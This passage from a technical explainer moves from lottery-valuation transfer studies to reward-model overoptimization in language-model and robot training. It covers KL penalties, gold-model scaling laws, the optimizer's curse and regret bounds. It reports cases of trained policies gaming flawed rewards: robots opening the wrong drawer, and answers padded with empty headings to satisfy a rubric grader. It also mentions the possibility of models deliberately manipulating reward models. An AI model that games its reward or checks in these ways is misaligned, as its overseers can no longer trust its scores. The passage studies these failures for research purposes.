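Andrews and colleagues also tried to predict, for each pair of pools, the ratio of the forest's error to CPT's. They used only sample sizes and facts about the lotteries, such as the average prize and the range of probabilities, not how people had valued them. Predicting the same ratio for every pair gave a mean squared error of 2.57. Using facts about both pools reduced this to 0.76. Facts about the training pool alone reduced it to about 1, while facts about the test pool alone barely helped. The forest's relative performance thus depends mostly on which lotteries it was trained on.

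Whether the larger prize varied within the training pool explains much of this. In three pools, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities changed, so a forest trained on one of them can't learn that people prefer larger prizes. When the forest was trained on one of these pools, its error averaged about 5.5 times CPT's, compared with 1.4 times for all other pairs.

Those three pools supply the training data for 129 pairs, or 6.8% of the total. Since the upper end of the forecast interval depends on the worst 5%, these pools could largely explain the forest's figure of 6.42. Without these pools, the theories still have an advantage, but a much smaller one than the main comparison suggests.

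The accuracy of these predictions is also less impressive than it looks. Each pool appears in many pairs and can nearly be identified from its sample size and lotteries. Unless all the pairs involving a pool were held out together, the prediction method could have learned which pools cause problems without learning why. The finding about the three pools is more convincing because it has a clear explanation.

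### Three imaginary pools

Andrews and colleagues illustrate the argument with an example in which everyone in one pool values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree fitted to this pool predicts $3 for every lottery. Expected utility fits the pool just as well, with a value of η that makes the $10 lottery worth $3.

Now test both on a pool where people value the same lottery at $4. Both predict $3 and are wrong by $1. In a third pool, the lottery pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. The tree still predicts $3, which is less than the worst possible prize. Expected utility predicts about $10.8. (The paper gives η as 0.64, but the value that fits the first pool is 0.42, which makes the prediction $10.87.)

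Most of this success comes from a very weak assumption, that a lottery is worth no less than its smaller prize and no more than its larger one. Someone who dislikes risk also values a lottery at no more than its average payout, which is $11 here. They must therefore value this lottery at between $10 and $11, whatever their η, so expected utility's prediction was almost certain to be close.

A theory improves extrapolation only if its assumptions hold for the new inputs. Expected utility does much worse on lotteries that offer a small chance of a large prize. With η at 0.42, it values a 1% chance of $100 at 3 cents, but people who buy lottery tickets pay more than the average payout for such chances. If a pool valued this lottery at $2, the tree's prediction of $3 would be off by $1, and expected utility's by almost $2.

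CPT can accommodate such people. Keeping the same utility curve and setting δ = 1 and γ = 0.5 raises the predicted value to $1.57. But when δ is 1, an even chance has a weight of one half whatever γ is, so every γ fits the first pool's $3 valuation equally well. To choose γ, the analyst needs training lotteries with other probabilities.

### Limits of the comparison

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Researchers choose whom to study and which lotteries to use, and the next pool may come from a different kind of experiment. Treating each paper as one domain, which leaves 14 domains, relaxes the assumption that pools within a paper are independent. The guarantee then falls to 65%, but the flexible methods still transfer worse.

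Andrews and colleagues also considered a new pool drawn from a population with a different mix of pools. They reweighted the 44 pools to find the weights that made each method's errors as high as possible. For any limit on the weights, CPT's worst-case error was no higher than the forest's at the median and every higher percentile. They then applied the same weights to both methods, choosing those most favorable to the forest. CPT still had the lower normalized error from about the 87th percentile upward.

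Reweighting the 44 pools can't help if none of them resembles the new one. All of them come from experiments with two-prize lotteries. An insurer who used these data to predict which coverage customers will buy would be extrapolating to a new kind of decision, so the forecast intervals wouldn't apply. Andrews and colleagues similarly note that data from before and after a policy change are unlikely to be exchangeable. A valid interval would require records of how similar predictions turned out after earlier changes.

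The flexible methods might also do better under other conditions. Andrews and colleagues used default settings for both, and they report that tuning the settings within the training pool made transfer worse. Such tuning favors accuracy on familiar lotteries. When they trained on three pools instead of one, the forest's interval shrank considerably, though CPT still did better. They also tuned the settings across pools in that version, so the more varied data may not explain all of the improvement.

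### Later evidence and combined models

Liang, a co-author of the transfer study, writes that its result echoes a 2019 comparison by Gechter and colleagues, in which structural economic models gave better recommendations for cash-transfer programs in new settings than black-box methods did. Liang still calls for more tests of how widely the result applies. Wu, another co-author, describes the evidence as "suggestive" in *Computational Methods in Economics* (2026), a dissertation that includes a later version of the study.

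Liang also discusses a 2025 experiment in which Vafa and colleagues used a foundation model, a large network trained for later adaptation to other tasks, to predict planetary orbits. The model predicted the orbits almost perfectly, but it extrapolated poorly when they adapted it to a small data set where success required Newton's laws.

Models built on theory also need suitable training data. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a model of preferences and decision errors to language models' play in one of three economic games, then used it to predict their play in the other two. One game provided better training data than the others for all three language models and on all six measures of accuracy.

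Other researchers combine theory with flexible methods. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025) describes BEAST-GB, a model that uses quantities from a behavioral theory as inputs to a machine-learning algorithm. The paper concludes that theory can improve predictions of human choices even when data are plentiful and the theory alone predicts poorly. In another paper with the same title, Plonsky and colleagues report that BEAST-GB won an open prediction competition, outperformed deep learning on large data sets and generalized well across experiments.

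*Teaching Economics to the Machines* uses theory at an earlier stage. It trains a neural network first on artificial data generated by an economic model, then on real data, which can correct the theory where it is wrong. This method priced options substantially better than either the economic model or a network trained on real data alone. But the real data can't correct the theory for options unlike any in that data.

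## Reward models under optimization

Researchers compared models of gambles on lotteries that they had not picked to expose the models' errors. Reward models face a harder test because developers train a language model to write whatever the reward model scores highly, so errors in the scores help determine which new answers the reward model has to judge.

### The training loop

The standard procedure has four steps, as Liu and colleagues describe it:

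1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers written by people. The result is the starting model.
2. Have the starting model write two answers to each of many prompts, and ask people which answer they prefer.
3. Fit a reward model to these comparisons.
4. Have the language model write new answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Repeat this many times.

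Step 4 is reinforcement learning, most often with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The answers change with every adjustment, but the reward model usually stays as it was after step 3.

The proxy score is the score that training maximizes. Researchers check it against a gold score from a source they trust more, such as human judges or a much larger model. Both scores usually rise early in training. Overoptimization begins when the gold score starts to fall while the proxy score keeps rising.

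A language model gives every possible text some positive probability, so strictly speaking no answer is outside the support. Extrapolation here therefore means scoring answers in regions with few comparisons.

### KL divergence and best-of-n selection

Researchers usually measure how far a language model has moved from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt it is

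KL = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers y, π(y) is the probability that the trained model writes y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model does. Researchers then average over prompts. The unit is the nat. Suppose the trained model writes only answers that were in the starting model's top 1% by some score, and keeps their relative frequencies. Each is then 100 times as likely as before, and the KL is ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

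Best-of-n selection raises the proxy score without any training. The starting model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If no two answers tie, the KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the starting model's distribution is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Let u be the share of the starting model's answers that a given answer outscores. For a random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has density nu^(n−1), which is also how many times more likely best-of-n sampling is to produce that answer than the starting model is. The KL divergence from the starting model is the average of the log of this ratio, ln n + (n − 1) ln u, over the winning answers. Since ln u averages −1/n for those answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 1.4 nats for best-of-10,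 5.9 for best-of-1,000, and 10.0 for best-of-60,000.

The formula doesn't include the scores, so keeping the longest of ten answers moves the output distribution exactly as far, by this measure, as keeping the most accurate one.

### The gold-model experiments

Measuring overoptimization with human judges is expensive because it takes many judgments at many stages of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the truth. They had this gold model label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs, and held out the rest. They then optimized a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, with best-of-n and with PPO, and tracked the gold score.

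The gold score rose and then fell under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that a different formula fitted each method. Both formulas give the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence, with the starting model's average gold score set to zero. Each has its own positive coefficients a and b, and the predicted score peaks where the derivative with respect to d is zero.

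| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(a − bd) | d(a − b ln d) |
| Derivative | a − 2bd | a − b − b ln d |
| Position of the peak | d = a/(2b) | d = e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b e^(a/b − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4 for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at 1.8, where d = 4.5 (a KL of 20 nats). If b is 0.44 instead, the peak moves to 13 nats. A developer who still stopped at 20 nats would lose only about 3% of the best possible gain, because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. Optimizing much further would lose far more.

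Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then checked its predictions up to n = 60,000. The formula extrapolated successfully, although the range of d grew by only about a third. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right close to the starting model, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. The researchers also warn that their curves may no longer hold if language models become capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

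The coefficient a describes how fast the gold score rises at first. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and the gap between its slope and a measures how much of the proxy's initial gain is not real improvement. Gao and colleagues attribute this gap to noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting answers that score two points higher on the proxy then raises the gold score by only one point on average.

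Noise of this kind shrinks the gain but can't reverse it, since a higher proxy score still means a higher gold score on average. Something else must cause the fall, and b measures its strength. Gao and colleagues expect the main cause to be the reward model's failure on answers outside its training distribution. This is their interpretation of the curve. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, and they allow that noise with a different distribution could also produce a fall.

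Larger reward models did better. For best-of-n, the coefficients *a* and *b* both changed smoothly with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fit all sizes, and *b* fell as the reward model grew. The size of the language model mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter model, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

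The gold model shared the GPT-3 architecture with the other models, so its errors may have been more like theirs than a human judge's would have been. The design also leaves out labeling mistakes, such as when people prefer an answer that only looks correct.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues (2022) found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Above that number, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. They didn't find a clean formula for the effect of data size.

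Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used larger models to look for one. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, each with 300 pairs of answers. They tested every proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, which allows best-of-n selection up to a KL of about 8.

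The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train it. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A statistical test couldn't separate √(ln M) from ln M, although it favored √(ln M) for the larger proxies. Curves of these two forms that agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons diverge outside that range. At 3 billion, ln M predicts about 18% more improvement over the 600-comparison proxy than √(ln M) does.

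Collecting more comparisons brings slow returns. A data set of M comparisons contains at most 2M answers, so the best of them is roughly a one-in-2M answer. Optimizing to a KL of K means selecting answers that are about one in e^K. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, the comparisons contain almost no answers like the ones optimization selects. Ten times as much data therefore raises this threshold by only 2.3 nats.

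Aouad and colleagues turn this into a bound. They assume that the gold scores of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. The average gain can then be no more than

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

They advise setting the KL budget in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. This advice rests mainly on the theory, because the fits they report concern the height of the peak rather than its position.

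The theory explains why the gain stops growing, but not why it turns into a loss. In the proof, an ideal reward model gives every answer its expected gold score given the comparisons, so an answer that nobody compared gets the average score. Optimizing against such a model would make the gold score level off. The gold score can fall only if the reward model scores some answers much too high.

### What a KL penalty does

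Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward, so that training maximizes

average reward − τ × KL,

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. As Liu and colleagues explain, the purpose is to keep the language model from drifting far from the starting model and exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. The exact solution is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/τ).

The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, so the penalty doesn't forbid any answer. With τ = 0.05, a default setting in one widely used implementation, if one answer scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 485 million. Under the preference formula given earlier, a one-point difference means only that a judge would prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Training normally stops well short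 of this solution, but a seemingly cautious penalty can permit this much optimization.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score at a given KL was the same whatever KL penalty they used. The penalty made training settle at a lower KL, so it worked like stopping early. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers caution that the result may be sensitive to other training settings.

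A low KL doesn't guarantee that the outputs are familiar. Suppose the starting model ends one answer in a million with a fake endorsement from a famous scientist, and the reward model happens to score such endings very highly. If training raises their share to 10% and changes nothing else, the KL is

0.1 × ln(100,000) + 0.9 × ln(0.9) ≈ 1.06 nats,

which is less than for best-of-10. Yet every tenth answer is now of a kind that a set of 90,000 comparisons would most likely not contain at all. KL is an average, so a drastic change in a minority of answers can cost little.

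KL can also be large when nothing important has changed. A model that switches to British spelling and a different bullet style moves away from the starting model without writing better or worse answers. Gao and colleagues make both points. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL budget that is safe for one method can't be used to set the budget for the other.

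KL also measures distance from the wrong point if the reward model's comparisons came from a source other than the initial policy. A company that buys a ready-made reward model, fitted to another model's answers, may be extrapolating before it starts training its own model, when KL is still zero.

### Retraining on current outputs

If overoptimization comes from scoring unfamiliar answers, collecting comparisons of the answers that the model now writes should reduce it. Gao and colleagues recommend doing this periodically, citing work by Bai and colleagues from 2022, and use their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)), and the total is

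d(a − b ln d + b ln k).

The gain over a single round is bd ln k. With a = 1 and b = 0.4 as before, four rounds would raise the gold score at d = 4.5 from 1.8 to 4.3. That is probably too optimistic. The formula implies that the benefit grows without limit as the rounds become shorter, because it applies the reinforcement learning curve where its slope is implausibly steep. Gao and colleagues didn't test the formula, and they acknowledge that it must fail at some point.

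New comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposed making better use of existing ones. No reward model can match human preferences perfectly everywhere. Even with unlimited data, training it on the starting model's answers produces the imperfect fit that works best for those answers. As the language model changes, a different fit would work better. This is covariate shift combined with a reward model that can't represent the true relation.

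Their remedy gives each old comparison a weight,

w = [π(y₁) π(y₂)] / [π₀(y₁) π₀(y₂)],

where y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, π is the current model and π₀ the starting model. If the current model is three times as likely to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times. Retraining the reward model with these weights makes it fit best where the language model now is.

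In a toy problem that illustrates the mechanism, the answers are points on a plane, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units, too few to fit the whole reward surface. When the reward model was fixed, the true reward rose, then fell as the model became less accurate on the current points. Reweighting twice brought the result close to the best possible.

They trained the language models in three stages of 100,000 samples each and retrained the reward model between stages. The table gives the percentage of cases in which an 8-billion-parameter gold model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

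| Language model and task | Fixed reward model | Reweighted reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The improvement is large for summaries and small for chat. The first row averages several runs, and the others come from one run each. In a separate test on summaries, GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and the final judgments, and the improvement was similar, from 57.0% to 70.4%.

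It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. Weights of this kind vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. A pair of answers that has become a million times more likely then counts only 1.4% more than before, and a ratio of 10⁵⁰ adds only 12%. They also changed the KL penalty at each stage so that it measured distance from the latest model instead of the starting model. In a single-run comparison on summaries, the standard method won 59.6% of the time. Changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came without any change to the reward model. Loosening the penalty throughout training also helped, though less than the full method.

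Reweighting also lacks relevant comparisons once the language model has changed enough. So the results support the view that reward models lose accuracy as the answers change, but they don't show what new comparisons would achieve.

### Thin data at the top of the scale

Best-of-n tests the extrapolation claim more cleanly because it selects every answer from samples of the unchanged starting model. If the gold score falls as n grows, the answers with the highest proxy scores must be worse than those with slightly lower ones, even though both come from the same source as the training data.

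There is still very little data in this region. Gao and colleagues' 90,000 training comparisons contain 180,000 answers, and on average only three of those would be in the top one in 60,000 answers to their prompt. A reward model could fit the rest well and be badly wrong about these. More comparisons from the same source help, as both gold-model studies found, because they add a few more answers at the top.

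### Errors that were there from the start

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure in robot training that sparse data can't explain, because it was already common in the starting model's outputs. The study used Robometer, a reward model that estimates how likely it is that a robot succeeded, given camera images and an instruction. In a simulation, a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Luo and colleagues trained the robot's policy, the program that chooses its movements, against several different rewards. Before this training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of trials and a wrong one in 14.1%.

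| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, a second visual reward model | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's own record of task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Robometer was poor at telling successes from wrong-drawer failures. Given one of each from the untrained policy, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Across all failures the figure was 85%, because most failures were attempts that achieved almost nothing, and these were easy to recognize. A developer who looked only at this overall figure or at the success rate would have been satisfied with Robometer.

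The formula for the KL penalty shows why training made both successes and wrong-drawer failures more common. Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. Suppose every attempt gets the average score for its type and 1/τ is 2. The formula then gives 30% successes and 23% wrong-drawer failures, compared with 27% and 25% after actual training. In this simplified calculation the KL is 0.1 nats, less than for best-of-2, so even a strict KL limit would still have allowed wrong-drawer failures to increase.

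Luo and colleagues derive a rule from this. Under weak optimization, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. They tested the rule on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and leave a decoy alone. Before training, they predicted that Robometer would make the robot stack the decoy more often in one of three arrangements of the cubes. In that arrangement, the share of trials with this error rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two, it fell from 18% to zero.

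The problem also occurred on a physical robot. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the untrained policy, 24.2% after Robometer training, and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record. Measured by KL divergence, the Robometer policies moved about as far from the starting policy as policies trained on rewards that didn't cause the problem.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a reward model fails only after optimization reaches unfamiliar outputs. They don't rule out extrapolation, because outputs that are ordinary for the robot may still be unlike the training data of Robometer, a general-purpose model trained on other robots' recordings. Luo and colleagues suspect that this data had too few examples of the right action on the wrong object, and they recommend adding more. If they are right, this gap existed before anyone optimized against the reward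 model.

Their own fix needed no new data or labels. After each attempt, they used the simulator to put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, then rendered the images again and scored them with Robometer, so opening the wrong drawer earned no reward. Success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9.

Long answers are the most familiar case in language models, and they can arise in two ways. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model whose training answers are all fairly short, with the longer ones always better. The model extrapolates this trend without limit, so optimization produces answers far longer than any in the data. This is the same mistake as extending a cost curve's last slope to a giant firm. Long answers can also arise when length correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be longer. A reward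 model that rewards length itself then overrates padded answers even at ordinary lengths, and optimization favors them from the start.

Experiments suggest that length is only part of the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold score. Smaller models relied more on length when extrapolating. Correcting for length changed the tradeoff between KL and quality, but it didn't stop overoptimization and may have made it worse.

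### Graders that nobody fitted to comparisons

Many developers now replace the fitted reward model with a general-purpose language model that checks each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench-Hard, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. They used GPT-4o mini's grades as the proxy score and grades from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs about 20 times as much, as the gold score.

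Both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In a second experiment with science questions, the gold score fell much more steeply, from 67.5% to about 46%. By the end of that run, every answer filled the maximum length, mostly with repeated headings and placeholder lists that satisfied criteria about structure but added little content.

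A grader with a constant bias would shift the whole curve up or down, so it couldn't make one score fall as the other rises. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the gold grader's errors might change with the answers. The test prompts also came from a different source than the training prompts, so some of the decline may reflect poor transfer to new questions.

The curves look like those of Gao and colleagues, but nobody had fitted this grader, GPT-4o mini, to comparisons of the starting model's answers, so later answers could not have moved outside such data. The grader seems to have given higher scores to answers that looked organized, as it would have at any stage, and training made answers look more and more organized. Late answers could also have been unlike GPT-4o mini's own training data, but that seems less likely because headings and bulleted lists are among the most common features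 of chatbot answers.

Yang and colleagues' remedy, rubric dropout, fits this reading. It removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion earns a reward every time. Removing about half of the criteria raised the late average from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. The method gives the grader no information about unusual answers, so it can't be correcting how the grader extrapolates. Even with dropout, the science score fell 16 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, and they consider their explanation of why dropout works tentative.

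Automatic checks show the limits of the extrapolation claim most clearly. A program that tests whether a mathematical answer equals 42 is not fitted to data and is equally accurate for every answer. Training against it can still reward a lucky guess followed by invented reasoning, because the program checks only the result. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that all such rewards compress a complex goal into a simpler score, so very different answers can earn the same score. They also say that strong optimization pushes answers into regions where the grader had little data. Both problems can occur in the same training run.

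Extrapolation is only one cause of overoptimization. It is a good explanation when the reward model ranks ordinary answers correctly and fails only on extreme ones. To check this before training, a developer can draw a large sample of answers from the starting model and have trusted judges compare those the reward model scores highest with those it scores near the middle. If the top-scoring answers are no better, the reward model is already wrong about answers the starting model ordinarily produces, and keeping the KL divergence from that model low will only slow the damage.

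The way to fix a reward model that overrates padded answers depends on the cause. New comparisons would correct the model if it had extrapolated a reasonable preference for detail too far, or if padding happened to correlate with quality in the first set of answers. But if the judges themselves prefer padded answers, each new round of comparisons will reinforce the error.

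## Why optimization finds the errors of a fitted reward

In passive extrapolation, someone else chooses the new input. When a regulator uses a fitted cost curve to judge a merger, for example, the banks have proposed the merger, and the curve's prediction could be too high or too low. In optimized extrapolation, the input is chosen because the fitted function gives it a high score, as when a developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. An answer can score high because it is good or because the function overrates it, so overrated answers are more common among the winners than among answers in general. A function that is accurate enough for passive use can therefore still be unsafe to optimize.

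### One answer in a thousand

Suppose the true rewards of a language model's ordinary answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores these answers correctly. One answer in 1,000 is of an unfamiliar kind. These unfamiliar answers have a true reward of 0, the average for ordinary answers, but the reward model gives each of them a 6, a score that almost no ordinary answer gets.

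Standard tests would barely reveal the problem. The average error over the starting model's answers is 0.006 points. Only about one in 500 held-out pairs contains an unfamiliar answer, so held-out accuracy falls by at most 0.2 percentage points.

But best-of-n selection picks an unfamiliar answer whenever the sample contains one. If the n answers are drawn independently, this happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

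| Answers sampled | Chance of selecting an unfamiliar answer | Average true reward | Average true reward if the reward model had no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 3.85 |

True reward peaks at a little over 100 samples and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. This overoptimization occurs even though the reward model gives 99.9% of answers their exact true reward.

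The result depends on the direction and size of the error. If the reward model gave the unfamiliar answers −6 instead of 6, its average error would be just as large, but best-of-n would never select them and would lose almost nothing. If it gave them a 2, a sample of 1,000 would almost always contain an ordinary answer that scored higher. The result also depends on how the unfamiliar answers are spread across prompts. If they made up 10% of the answers to one prompt in 100 and never occurred elsewhere, best-of-1,000 would select them for only 1% of prompts.

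*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that the effect of selecting on a proxy depends on which outputs the proxy overrates. Its example has five possible outputs, with starting probabilities from 50% down to 0.5% and an average true reward of 0.31. It compares two proxies that each have a largest overestimate of 0.9. One overrates the two rarest outputs, which are low quality. As selection on this proxy strengthens, average true reward rises to about 0.68, then falls toward 0.10. The other proxy overrates the most common output most, and selecting on that proxy lowers true reward from the start.

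### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. They show that even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. Therefore

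estimate(chosen) − value(chosen) ≥ estimate(best) − value(best).

The right side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the left side can't average less than zero.

If the options have equal true values and the estimates have independent normal errors, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and 1.54 with ten. It is smaller when the true values differ, but not by as much as Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raises the figure from 0.22 to 0.54. The decision maker still picks the best of these three options 73% of the time.

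The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the estimate of a decision's value too optimistic, which doesn't mean the decision is bad. If all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. In this simple form, the curse is the effect of independent noise described earlier, which can't make the gold score fall.

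The highest estimate can be a bad choice if some estimates are much noisier than others. To correct for this, Smith and Winkler combine each estimate with prior knowledge. Suppose the values of a certain type of option have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Option A has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25, and option B has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4. If the values and errors are normally distributed, the best guess for each option is its estimate divided by 1 plus its error variance. This gives 1.6 for A and 0.6 for B, so A is the better choice. An unfamiliar answer with a high score resembles option B. Ben-Haim asks where the decision maker would get the necessary probabilities. This is especially hard to answer for unfamiliar answers, because there are few or no comparisons from which to estimate the size of the errors.

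The same bias affects developers who let an AI system propose changes to itself and keep those that test well. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that lowers performance by an amount e, tested with normal noise of standard deviation e. The change appears to help 16% of the time. When it does, the test overstates its effect by 1.53e on average, so a loss of e looks like a gain of about 0.5e.

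Minimizing a fitted cost function selects underestimated costs for the same reason. A reader of Gelman's article compares this to contractors bidding for a job, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost. This is called the winner's curse, and Gelman agrees that the mathematics is similar. If ten ways of splitting a telephone company would all cost the same, and the estimates had independent errors of 10%, the split with the lowest estimate would seem about 15% cheaper than it really was.

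Evans and Heckman did this kind of search in their test of the Bell System, looking for the split with the largest predicted saving. Errors from a single fitted function aren't independent, and Smith and Winkler explain that positively correlated errors reduce the disappointment. An error that affects every option equally doesn't change which one looks best. But the negative marginal costs described earlier made some splits look much cheaper than others, so the search favored those splits.

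### Low average error and high regret

Regret is the true reward lost by acting on a fitted function instead of the true one. It equals the average true reward of the best available policy minus that of the chosen policy. In the example with unfamiliar answers, best-of-1,000 has a regret of 2.05 points (3.24 − 1.19), although the reward model's average error is 0.006.

A standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, limits how far optimization can magnify an error. Let ε be the root-mean-square error over the starting model's answers. Let A be the average, over the selected answers, of π(y)/π₀(y), the factor by which selection has raised each answer's probability. Then

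average error over the selected answers ≤ ε√A.

For best-of-n without ties, A is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2, so best-of-1,000 can magnify ε about 22 times. In the example, ε is 0.19, so the average error of the selected answers can be at most 4.2 points. The actual average is 3.8, which is close to the worst case for that ε. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a similar result for regret, which can grow in proportion to ε√n, up to logarithmic factors.

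The same paper warns that a high win rate under the fitted reward doesn't imply low regret. The best of n answers outscores a fresh answer with probability n/(n + 1), because the fresh answer is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1. For best-of-1,000 this is 99.9%, whether or not the scores are right. In the example, the selected answer has a higher true reward than a fresh one only about 68% of the time.

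*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which several standard safeguards fail together. An analyst uses historical data to choose the best level of a treatment. The treatment was randomly assigned, the fitted model is accurate and calibrated on the historical data, and the analyst fits and evaluates on separate parts of the data. The treatment level that looks best can still have a large predicted benefit and no true benefit, because the model makes its large errors where data are sparse, and choosing the highest prediction selects a level there. The example is stylized, but the paper argues that simple methods such as linear regression can behave similarly when there are many variables.

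### Coverage and pessimism

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study which data are enough to guarantee low regret. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features and that judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry–Luce model.

They begin with an example of failure, in which four possible answers differ in two relevant features. Suppose one feature is an invented citation, which lowers the reward by 1, and the other is a short summary, which raises it by 0.1.

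| Answer | Invented citation | Summary | True reward | Coverage term after 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | −0.9 | 100 |
| 2 | Yes | No | −1.0 | 100 |
| 3 | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 0.1 | 1 |

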